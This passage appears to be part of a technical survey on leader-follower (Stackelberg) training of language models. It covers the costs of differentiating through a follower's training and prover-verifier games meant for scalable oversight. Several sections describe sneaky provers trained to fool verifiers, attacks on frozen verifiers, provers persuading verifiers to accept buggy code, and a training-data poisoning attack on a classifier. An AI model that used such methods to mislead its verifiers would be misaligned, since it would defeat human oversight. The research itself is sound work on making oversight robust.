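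Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization*, kept the Stackelberg gradient for a more demanding task. Their leader designs a robot's body by adding and removing limbs, and the follower learns to control that body. These edits are discrete, so the leader cannot differentiate through them and uses scores instead. PPO's limit on the size of each update keeps the training stable. They report results 20.66 per cent better than the strongest earlier methods on average, and 32.02 per cent better on complex three-dimensional tasks.

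The designer's and controller's losses suggest that the gain comes from correcting for a controller that has not reached its best response. The designer's objective is the controller's return plus rewards for the structure of the body, which the controller cannot affect. At the controller's best response, g_y is therefore zero and the correction vanishes, as in a zero-sum game. Training the controller for longer between design changes would reduce the need for the correction.

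## What would it take to differentiate through a large language model's training?

The response-gradient experiments described so far used networks with at most a few million parameters. In a realistic oversight game, the prover would be a language model with billions. Hammond and Adam-Day call the inverse-Hessian product intractable for a large prover and suggest LOLA's assumed learning rate as a substitute. For a follower with 8 billion parameters, calculating the product would take a lot of compute but would not be impossible. A bigger obstacle is that the exact formula applies to a follower at its optimum, which a language model trained by reinforcement learning rarely reaches.

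### Storing the training run

Unrolling requires the follower's state before every simulated update. Language models usually train with Adam, whose state consists of the weights and two running averages (moments) per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. At 4 bytes per number, the state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 billion × 3 × 4 bytes, or 96 GB. Saving it at each of 200 steps takes about 19 TB. This excludes the network's intermediate values, which the computer needs for only one step at a time.

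Checkpointing saves some of the states and recomputes the rest. If the designer saves every 14th state, the computer works backwards one segment at a time. It reruns training from the last saved state, differentiates through those steps and deletes the recomputed states, then does the same from the saved state before. It never holds more than about 28 states, or 2.7 TB, but it has to run the 200 steps a second time.

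*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea recursively. Its algorithm, REPLAY, splits the run into k segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and repeats the procedure inside each segment. For T steps, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and runs the training 1 + log_k T times. Taken at face value, these formulas give about 15 states (1.5 TB) and nearly nine runs for k = 2 and T = 200.

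The recomputed states must match the originals, so training must be deterministic. A follower trained by reinforcement learning samples new text at every step, but the designer can save that text and reuse it when recomputing the states. If each of 200 steps uses 512 responses of 512 tokens, the saved text is 52 million tokens, or about 0.2 GB.

However, a gradient computed from saved text leaves out part of the follower's response, because a follower trained against a slightly different leader would also have generated different text during training. Automatic differentiation misses this effect for the same reason that it omits a term from the follower's Hessian. Including it requires the noisy score terms from the previous section.

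Training only an adapter reduces the storage much further. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each weight matrix. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, rank-16 adapters on every layer have about 42 million parameters. Each saved state then takes 0.5 GB, so 200 take 100 GB. The computation shrinks far less, because every gradient still has to pass through the whole network.

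### Solving for the inverse Hessian

The alternative to unrolling is to solve H w = g_y. The full Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter follower would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the solver must use Hessian-vector products instead. The closest published work is on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had more weight. They use the same inverse-Hessian product as the response gradient.

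*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares several solvers, including conjugate gradient, run for 50 to 2,000 iterations, and LiSSA, a truncated series that can use a new batch of text for every term, run for 500 to 10,000. Each batch had 32 sequences of 512 tokens. The table assumes batches of this size for a range of solves and counts each product as two gradient evaluations.

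| Hessian-vector products | Gradient evaluations | Sequences, with a new batch each time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | 9,600 | 5 million |
| 500 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 8 million |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 33 million |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 | 164 million |

A gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the last row requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 11 hours. At that rate, 1,000 leader updates would take about 11,000 chip-hours for these solves alone, which is expensive but affordable for a well-funded laboratory.

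In supervised learning, the sequences come from an existing dataset. A follower trained with reinforcement learning has to generate them itself, because its Hessian is an average over its current behaviour. The 320,000 sequences in the last row are therefore fresh samples for a single leader update. Conjugate gradient needs less text but more computation, because it requires the same Hessian at every iteration and so reprocesses the same saved responses each time. With 10,000 saved responses and 100 iterations, it would take about 62,500 gradient evaluations on batches of 32. These counts may be too low for an accurate answer, because the noise in reinforcement-learning curvature may require larger batches.

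#### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) avoids long solves by fitting an easily inverted approximation to the curvature. The method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. It estimates one matrix from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs. It uses the eigenvectors of these two small matrices as the directions of curvature and measures the curvature's strength in each direction. Inverting the approximation then only requires dividing by each strength plus a damping term.

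They applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters and checked its accuracy on smaller networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was much faster when they needed many solves. Both did better than replacing the inverse with the identity matrix. This matters for the response gradient because the smaller experiments described earlier left it unclear whether heavily damped methods lost anything by using little of the follower's curvature. For influence functions on a language model, using the curvature gave better results.

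These results cover only supervised pretraining and only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights, which make up most of a transformer. Grosse and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed. EK-FAC also needs a lot of memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight, or 5.25 if one side is four times as wide as the other. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives totals of about 70 billion numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model and 320 billion for a 35-billion-parameter model. At the smaller model's ratio of about ten numbers per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter follower would need about 80 billion numbers, or 320 GB at four bytes each.

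*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses EK-FAC to rescale the steps of a truncated series, so that flat and steep directions converge at similar speeds. In its experiments, a few hundred iterations were enough, which corresponds to the top of the table.

But an influence function is computed for a model that has finished training, so researchers fit the approximation once and reuse it. In leader-follower training, the follower changes after every leader update, so the designer would have to refit EK-FAC repeatedly or accept a slightly outdated version. The comparison of solvers used 10,000 iterations for one fit.

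### Why the trained follower is not at an optimum

The formula −H⁻¹B follows from the condition that the follower's gradient is zero. Grosse and colleagues name two problems with this condition in modern neural networks. The optimum is often not unique, so H can be singular. Developers also stop training before convergence, to save money and avoid overfitting. Away from an optimum, H may have negative eigenvalues, and the formula's meaning isn't obvious.

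Their remedy is to consider a hypothetical model that responds to the new objective but is penalized for moving its outputs and weights away from their current values. This model's response has an exact formula, in which H is replaced by a matrix that never has negative eigenvalues, plus a damping term. They tested EK-FAC against this hypothetical response because real retraining would have taken too much compute. As with damping, a leader that used this method might underestimate how far the real follower will move.

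Reinforcement learning adds further difficulties. Many language models train with PPO or a variant of it, whose objective uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model generated the text. If a token did better than expected, its gradient drops to zero once this ratio exceeds a limit, often 1.2. For example, a token that started at a probability of 0.5 stops contributing above 0.6. The second derivatives are also zero there, so a leader that differentiates this clipped objective would calculate that the token's probability cannot respond. But the follower can keep adapting, because the next batch starts again from a ratio of 1.

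Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for tasks with checkable answers, creates a different problem. It generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the results are always +1 and −1. The follower's update is then the same whether the verifier scores the responses 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. The derivative of the update with respect to the scores is zero until their order switches, when the update jumps.

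If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the gradient. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, found that this happened in 74 per cent of groups when a model with 1 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. Such a follower has a gradient near zero but is far from its best response. A follower at its best response still shows a nonzero gradient in any finite batch, because the sampled tokens vary. The size of the measured gradient is therefore a poor test of whether the implicit formula applies.

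### The shortcut with a KL penalty

If the follower's objective includes a KL penalty, the leader can sometimes do without the Hessian. The single-claim example in the section on best responses used this, and it holds for any leader loss.

Take one question. Let π₀(m) be the probability that the reference model sends message m, π(m) the probability that the follower sends it, and r(m) the reward that the leader's current parameters give it. The follower maximises

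Σ π(m) [ r(m) − β log(π(m)/π₀(m)) ].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π\*(m) = π₀(m) exp(r(m)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(m) = β log(π\*(m)/π₀(m)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the follower's objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the follower. The KL divergence is zero if π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the follower's only best response.

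The leader can differentiate π\* directly. Since the derivative of log Z is the average of ∇ₓ r(m) under π\*, divided by β,

∇ₓ log π\*(m) = [ ∇ₓ r(m) − E(∇ₓ r) ] / β.

Raising the reward for a message makes it more likely only if its reward rises by more than the average. Let ℓ(m) be the leader's loss when the follower sends m. Differentiating the leader's average loss gives

response gradient = E(∇ₓ ℓ) + Cov(ℓ, ∇ₓ r)/β.

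The first term is the direct gradient and the second is the response correction. The covariance is positive for a leader parameter if raising that parameter mainly increases the rewards of messages that give the leader a high loss. To estimate the correction, the designer samples messages from the follower, computes the leader's loss and the gradient of the reward for each, takes the covariance and divides by β. This doesn't require the follower's weights or second derivatives.

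The Hessian drops out because it cancels with a factor in B. In the rewritten objective, the follower's loss is, up to a constant, β times its KL divergence from π\*. At the minimum, the Hessian of this loss is β times the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the follower's output probabilities are to its parameters. The same matrix appears in B if the follower has one adjustable number per message.

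The cancellation is generally incomplete for a neural network, but the relationship suggests another use for EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues explain that the matrix EK-FAC approximates equals the Fisher matrix in ordinary language models. A designer could therefore fit EK-FAC to text that the follower generates, multiply the resulting matrix by β and use that in place of H. This would be justified only if the follower had reached the ideal distribution.

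#### A fallacy and an abstention

Suppose the prover can send a fallacy or abstain, and the reference model does each half the time. The verifier is the leader, and it gives a reward of θ = 0.5 for the fallacy and 0 for abstaining. Its loss is 1 if the prover sends the fallacy and 0 if it abstains. This loss has no direct gradient with respect to θ, since θ affects it only through the prover's behaviour.

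The ideal prover sends the fallacy with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ/β)). The covariance is p(1 − p), so the slope of the leader's loss with respect to θ is p(1 − p)/β.

| β | Probability of the fallacy | Slope with respect to θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |

As in the single-claim example, the response is weak when the penalty is very strong or very weak. The slope peaks at about 0.45 near β = 0.32 and is almost zero at β = 0.05.

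A verifier that follows this gradient makes almost no progress at first. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact gradients, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 takes seven steps at β = 0.25 and about 550 at β = 0.05. Sampling makes matters worse. At β = 0.05, the prover abstains about once in 22,000 messages, so 96 per cent of 1,000-message batches contain no abstentions and give an estimated covariance of exactly zero. If a batch contains an abstention, the estimate is about 0.02, which is 22 times too large.

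Convergence theory also suggests that training needs far more samples when regularisation is weak. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* measures accuracy by ε, the squared length of the leader's gradient. Its method needs Õ(ε⁻³) samples with a fixed entropy bonus and Õ(ε⁻¹⁰) if the bonus fades to zero. For ε = 0.1, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms ignored, that is 1,000 samples versus 10 billion.

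### What the shortcut assumes

The formula assumes that the follower has enough capacity to represent π\* for every question at once, although one set of weights produces all the answers. For followers that fall short, Saxena and colleagues show that the error in the gradient of the follower's expected return is at most proportional to the penalty's strength multiplied by terms that measure the mismatch with the ideal policy. The formula for the response divides by the same strength, so the mismatch remains even when the penalty is weak.

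It also assumes that training has converged. In the two-message example with β = 0.05, suppose the prover starts at the reference model and takes 200 exact gradient steps of size 1 on the log-odds of sending the fallacy. It then sends the fallacy with probability 0.984, whereas at convergence the probability would be 0.99995.

| | Slope with respect to θ |
|---|---|
| Ideal prover | 0.0009 |
| Covariance formula, using the messages the prover sends after 200 steps | 0.32 |
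| Exact derivative through the 200 steps | 0.044 |

The last row shows how this prover would respond if the designer changed θ and retrained it. The ideal formula gives about a fiftieth of that value, and applying the formula to the prover's actual messages gives seven times that value. At β = 0.25, 200 steps bring the prover close to the ideal, and the three values agree to within a few per cent. The shortcut is therefore most reliable when the penalty is moderately strong.

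Convergence also depends on exploration. Suppose a fallacy earns a reward of 1, all other messages earn 0, and the reference model produces the fallacy once in a million responses. With β = 0.05, the ideal follower multiplies the fallacy's weight by exp(20), about 485 million, and sends it 99.8 per cent of the time. But a follower that trains on 200 batches of 512 responses has about a 90 per cent chance of never producing it. Such a follower would look harmless, and so would the covariance estimated from its messages. A later attacker with a bigger search budget could still find the fallacy.

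Finally, the follower has to optimise the stated objective. In the two-message example, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes θ, because the fallacy gets the same normalised reward whether θ is 0.5 or 0.1. If the KL penalty is a separate term, the follower learns the same policy for both values, so the true slope is zero, whereas the formula gives 0.42 at β = 0.25. A designer who uses the formula should leave out this division.

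The formula provides a simple test of these assumptions. For an ideal follower, β log(π(m)/π₀(m)) − r(m) is the same for every message m that answers a given question. Developers can compute it from the probabilities and rewards they usually record during training. If it varies widely between messages, the follower isn't close to the ideal. But the test can't detect messages the follower never generates.

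### Large-scale experiments with supervised followers

Engstrom and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that differentiating through a long training run can work. They call the resulting gradient a metagradient. In their experiments, the leader is a set of training choices, such as the weight on each example, and the follower is a model that learns from labelled data.

With standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally no help for optimisation, because tiny changes to the training set-up had erratic effects on the final model. Engstrom and colleagues therefore measured how smoothly different procedures respond to such changes. They changed the set-up slightly in a random direction, repeated the change, and checked whether the model's parameters kept moving the same way. For a small image classifier, a wider network, a smaller final output and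 a different placement of the normalisation layers all made the response smoother, with a minor loss of accuracy.

With smoother training, the method improved several choices that developers usually make by trial and error. In the language-model experiment, the follower was Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and only a LoRA adapter was trained. The leader chose how often to include each of 270,679 training examples. Compared with training on all the data, this raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on reasoning tasks and 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. An earlier selection method gained nothing on the reasoning tasks and 0.5 points on the knowledge test.

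Another experiment is closer to a game with conflicting objectives. The leader altered a small fraction of the training images to make the resulting classifier as inaccurate as possible. This lowered accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent, while the best previous attack had lowered it only to 91. Anticipating the follower's training clearly helped the leader. But the follower learned from fixed labels by a deterministic procedure, so the experiment did not involve the noise and exploration problems of reinforcement learning.

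Other work reduces the cost by unrolling very little or by avoiding second derivatives:

- *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) trains a shared LoRA adapter so that one gradient step on a short document makes the model better at answering questions about it. The outer training also sets the size of that step for each part of the adapter. With only one step to unroll, storage is not a problem, but the method anticipates only that step.
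- *ScaleBiO* (2024) uses a first-order bilevel method to choose how much weight each source of training data should get. It reports better results than several standard ways of selecting data, on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its convergence guarantee assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, which large language models do not have.

The follower's size alone therefore doesn't rule out leader-follower optimisation. In supervised learning, a leader can use first-order methods with followers four times as large as the 8-billion-parameter example.

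### Large-scale experiments with reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning results are fewer, and most use games where the response correction vanishes once the follower has adapted. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* trains models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using ordinary gradients and a follower that learns faster than the leader. The leader writes a response, and the follower tries to write one that people would prefer. The game is zero-sum, including the KL penalties, so the leader needs no correction when the follower is at its best response.

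Singh and colleagues trained both players by reinforcement learning, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One model, the solver, attempts a problem, and another, the critic, comments on the attempt. The solver then tries again and earns a reward if its final answer is correct. The critic leads and receives the same reward. Their algorithm, Bi-NAC, uses the penalty method described earlier. With λ as the penalty strength, the critic's gradient is

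(1 + λ) × (its policy gradient with the current solver) − λ × (its policy gradient with a fully adapted solver).

An ablation on 500 mathematics problems, with 1-billion-parameter models, tested which parts of the method mattered:

| Critic trained | Solver trained | Bilevel term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 35.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 38.0% |
| No, generic fixed comments | Yes | No | 39.6% |
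| Yes | Yes | No | 41.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 46.6% |

In the last two rows, the version that leads does 4.8 percentage points better, but leading may not be the cause. Because the players share a reward, the bilevel correction vanishes once the solver has fully adapted, as it did for the robot designer and its controller. Any benefit from it must come while the solver is still adapting, or from side effects such as larger steps.

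The difference is also small relative to its standard error, which is about 3 points for 500 problems if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Comparing answers problem by problem could reduce that error, but the paper's table includes no error estimates. Another table in the paper lists 44.6 per cent for what appears to be the same pair of models that scored 46.6. A single model playing both roles scored 46.8 per cent, so the gain did not depend on having a separate leader.

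The experiment shows that the penalty method is practical for small language models. Training the two 1-billion-parameter models took 16.5 hours. Training a single 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO took 18.5 hours, and that model reached 41.4 per cent.

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* tests a game in which the correction should persist. The follower is a language model that learns to write cheerful tweets, and the leader is the reward model that trains it. The leader's objective is to predict which of two tweets written by the follower a person would prefer. Yang, Gao and Yuan also describe learning from human feedback this way. If the leader changes the reward, the follower writes different tweets, which changes the comparisons the leader has to predict. As in a prover-verifier game, the two objectives differ but are not opposed.

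The paper also uses a penalty method, but it updates both copies of the follower alongside the leader, without waiting for either copy to converge. This method reached a substantially better solution than comparable first-order methods. But the language model was small, and the follower was not trained to mislead.

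## How are language-model leaders and followers trained in practice?

The systems in this section train a follower against a fixed or slowly changing leader, then update the leader in the ordinary way, without differentiating through the follower's training. They differ mainly in how much the follower trains between leader updates.

Most language-model leader-follower setups are prover-verifier games. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover both solves a problem and explains its solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split these tasks between a model that solves the problem and another that rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it.

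| System | Leader | How the leader learns | Follower training per leader update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, erasure channel | Neither in training; the verifier in the final tests | Gradient steps | A fifth of a step |
| Anil and colleagues, plus signs | The same | Gradient steps | One step, rising to as many as 15 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier | Supervised retraining on solutions from earlier rounds | Reinforcement learning to an early stop, or for 4,000 or 8,000 steps |
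| Kim and Lee | Verifier | Supervised retraining for 4 epochs | Reinforcement learning for up to 8 epochs |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs | Verifier in theory, neither in training | Reinforcement learning | Both players train side by side |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, code | The same | Fine-tuning on its own correct decisions | One round of fine-tuning |
| *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* | The model that answers first | Gradient steps | Continuous, at a faster learning rate |

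### The small-network precedent

Anil and colleagues alternated ordinary gradient steps between the prover and the verifier. They thought this would be enough because every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of their game is also a Nash equilibrium, and because earlier work had found that simple alternating updates do about as well as more elaborate methods in adversarial games.

In the erasure-channel task, the prover's gradient passes through the verifier's network. The prover picks one of 16 tokens, and the software treats this discrete choice as continuous, so the prover learns how a different token would change the verifier's answer. But this is still the ordinary gradient, because it ignores how the verifier's weights will change in later training.

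The verifier took five steps for every prover step, to keep it from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. A leading verifier should do the opposite and wait for the prover to adapt. The schedule also matches the convergence theorem for this task, which assumes a fast verifier and a prover that uses its ordinary gradient. After about 400 iterations, the verifier had learned the right protocol.

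The schedule was different in the plus-sign task, where each image is a 10 × 10 grid with one red or blue plus sign. The players began with one step each. If the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 per cent for 20 consecutive steps, the prover was given more steps, up to 15. The follower therefore trained faster than the leader as the verifier improved. Anil and colleagues say this schedule helped turn nearly robust protocols into fully robust ones, but they give no figures for training without it.

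#### Attacking the frozen verifier

High accuracy in training doesn't show that a verifier can check proofs. The verifier may rely on an irrelevant feature that the current prover's false messages share and that a better prover would remove. Anil and colleagues therefore ran the two attacks described earlier on frozen verifiers. In one, they retrained the prover for another 500 steps. In the other, they searched for convincing messages, using curvature information to make the search efficient.

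| | Share of true claims accepted | Share of false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plus signs, retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plus signs, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Verifiers trained with a cooperative prover, all four tests | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The numbers in the last column of the paper's tables fit specificity, the share of false claims rejected, and the captions also use that term. The column's label, "precision", can't be right, because precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, so it can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.

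The reported verifiers were far more robust than the cooperative ones, but they were selected for passing these tests. On the erasure channel, training continued until the frozen verifier had perfect scores. On the plus signs, the results come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against optimised messages, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiments therefore show that alternating updates can produce a robust verifier, but they don't measure how often this happens.

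### Retraining in rounds

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover samples its message one token at a time, so it cannot receive a gradient through the message as it did on the erasure channel. It learns by reinforcement learning instead.

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains by supervised learning to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its data come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
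2. The new verifier is frozen, and the prover trains against its scores with PPO. One language model plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on its prompt.

Both models restart from the same initial weights in every round, and only the mix of solutions in the verifier's training data changes between rounds. The two models train on separate halves of the problems.

The verifier leads in that it is fixed while the prover responds, but its own update includes no estimate of that response. It learns to do well against provers it has already been trained against. This resembles fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies.

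#### How past attacks substitute for foresight

Suppose incorrect solutions in the first few rounds have a recognisable style. A verifier that judges by style accepts all correct solutions and only 10 per cent of incorrect ones, for an average error of 5 per cent. A verifier that checks the reasoning misjudges about 20 per cent of each kind. Supervised training favours the style rule because its average error is lower.

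The sneaky prover then learns to imitate the helpful style, and the style rule accepts everything it writes. If these imitations make up a share w of the incorrect solutions in the verifier's data, the style rule's average error is 5 + 45w per cent. The verifier switches to checking the reasoning once w exceeds one third. A leader that anticipated the imitation would have checked the reasoning from the start.

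How long the switch takes depends on the data mixture. If four earlier batches had the recognisable style and every batch has equal weight, the verifier switches after three batches of imitations. Kim and Lee instead double the weight with each round, so the latest batch always makes up more than half of the data, and one batch of imitations is enough. But old attacks quickly lose weight. An attack that appeared in only one batch would make up about 3 per cent of the data four rounds later.

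Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last.

#### The choice of reward

That result depended on the prover's reward. The most successful version compares each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it fits the prover's role and the negative of the difference when it does not. A solution that scores below average gets −1, even if it fits the role.

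This departs from the conditions of the equilibrium theorem, which require a solution that fits the role to always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that broadly meets those conditions, but training went worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing. The two roles kept distinct styles, and the number of steps needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the verifier learned little from examples that were so easy to tell apart, though they may not have found the best settings for this reward.

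#### Results

With the better reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. To check whether this was a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attackers succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several rounds.

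The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong. However, the researchers had tuned the mixture of past solutions for the smaller verifier by checking whether its robustness rose across rounds, so that rise is partly a result of the tuning. They reused this mixture for the other sizes without retuning it.

In the main human study, contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions in later rounds. The helpful prover ended up about as easy to check as the original model and considerably more accurate. A prover trained only to get correct answers was more accurate still, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the two provers a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at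 about 60 per cent and the other prover's at about 80 per cent.

The smallest and largest verifiers both worked badly. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, robustness didn't improve over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they can't rule out poor settings as the cause.

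### Separating solving from explaining

To remove the legibility tax, Kim and Lee train a solver for accuracy and then freeze it. A "faithful translator" rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier will accept, while keeping the solver's answer. A "sneaky translator" has the correct answer and argues for a different one. The verifier still predicts whether each final answer is correct.

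The training schedule is close to that of Kirchner and colleagues, but the models are smaller. The solver and translators start from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. In each of eight rounds, the translators restart from their base model and train against the latest verifier. A new verifier, also restarted from its base model, then trains on the accumulated translations. Translator training updates only a small adapter, uses a KL penalty of β = 0.001, and stops early if the sneaky translator becomes more convincing than the faithful one.

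| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of test cases. Its prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it, so the matching accuracy is little evidence of whether the verifier or a person can check the result. Kim and Lee did not test legibility on people. They report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to produce convincing solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

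The printed sample solutions give some reason for doubt. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 42 and 126, then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. The translation is shorter than it was before training, but it has lost the step a reader would need to tell which answer is right. This is only one example, but accuracy figures would not reveal this kind of failure.

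The ordinary game's low score also overstates the benefit of splitting the roles. In the reproduction, the prover had to write its explanation without first working out the answer, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of its poor accuracy. They also stopped that run at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one after eight epochs. A fairer comparison would let the prover reason privately and then write a separate explanation for the verifier.

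### Learning from successful conversations

Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions, and trained the players with less separation between leader and follower.

Their smaller task is to decide whether two graphs of 7 to 11 points have the same structure. Both players are small networks trained by independent PPO, in which each player treats the other as part of its environment and does not anticipate the other's learning. Over 10 seeds, verifiers that could question a single prover learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. They could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that only received a message did not improve, since they could not run this check.

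The larger task uses GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier has to decide whether a Python program meets its specification, and the prover argues that it does, whether or not that is true. The dataset has 4,877 programming questions, each with a correct program and one into which GPT-4o-mini has inserted a subtle bug. The median change is only seven characters.

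Both models train by expert iteration for eight rounds. In each round, the players hold a set of conversations, and each model is then fine-tuned on the ones in which it earned a reward. As in the previous two systems, fine-tuning restarts from the original model each round and uses all the successful conversations so far. Neither player trains to a best response against the other. The prover, for example, gets only one round of fine-tuning before it faces a changed verifier.

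Training each model only on its successful conversations creates a problem for a leader. When the prover persuades the verifier to accept a buggy program, that conversation goes into the prover's training data but not the verifier's, because the verifier was wrong. As a result, only the prover learns from the deception.

Selection can also amplify a bias in the verifier's decisions. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 30 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the buggy ones. It is then right about 30 per cent of the correct programs and 90 per cent of the buggy ones, so only a quarter of the examples selected for training end in acceptance. Fine-tuning on them makes the verifier even more reluctant to accept. Hammond and Adam-Day observed this pattern in debate, where a second prover argues for rejection, and in a verifier trained alone.

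To address this, they kept every conversation in part of the data and replaced the verifier's decision with the correct one. This part shrank from 80 per cent of the conversations to zero over training. This change greatly reduced the bias towards rejection and lowered the share of programs that the verifier always got wrong, under every protocol. The drop in that share was especially clear for debate.

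With the original training, every protocol did better than a verifier working alone. The best two, in which the verifier questions one or two provers, improved accuracy by around 11 per cent. But the remedy also made the solo verifier much more accurate, so part of the protocols' original advantage probably came from the solo verifier having been poorly trained.

Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that they did not use the more advanced methods their paper discusses, including the response gradient and LOLA. For the code task, they fine-tuned both models through OpenAI's commercial service, which returns a trained model but not the gradients or curvature that those methods require. They tested the verifier by sampling ten conversations per program with the prover it had trained against. Unlike the frozen-verifier attacks of Anil and colleagues and of Kirchner and colleagues, this test does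 not show how the verifier would handle a prover that had kept learning.

Some debate experiments do not train the judge. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael that trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions. The training made judges more accurate when they heard two opposing debaters, but not when they heard a single adviser. A fixed judge is a leader committed in the strongest sense, but because it is never updated, a response correction has no leader update to improve.

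### A follower that sees the answer

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, two players compete to write the answer that people would prefer. The game is about general preferences rather than oversight.

Here the follower sees the leader's actual answer, whereas in the usual Stackelberg game it knows only the leader's strategy and not the action that will be drawn from it. An example based on the paper's analysis shows how this changes the value of leading. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

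| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Share who prefer the leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 35% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader does best with A but still loses to C. If the players chose simultaneously, each could hold the other to an even result by choosing A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Committing to a visible answer therefore lowers the leader's result by 10 percentage points. The user benefits by getting a first answer that is hard to improve on and a second model that tries to improve it.

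Letting the follower see the leader's answer also removes most of the reason for a response correction. If the follower's best reply to A is C, it remains C however often the leader chooses A. A follower that can learn a separate reply to every answer therefore has the same best policy whatever the leader does, so its response Jacobian is zero. This is a stronger result than the cancellation in zero-sum games, where the follower's policy may still change. A real language model uses shared weights for all its replies, so a change in the leader's answers can still affect which replies it learns well.

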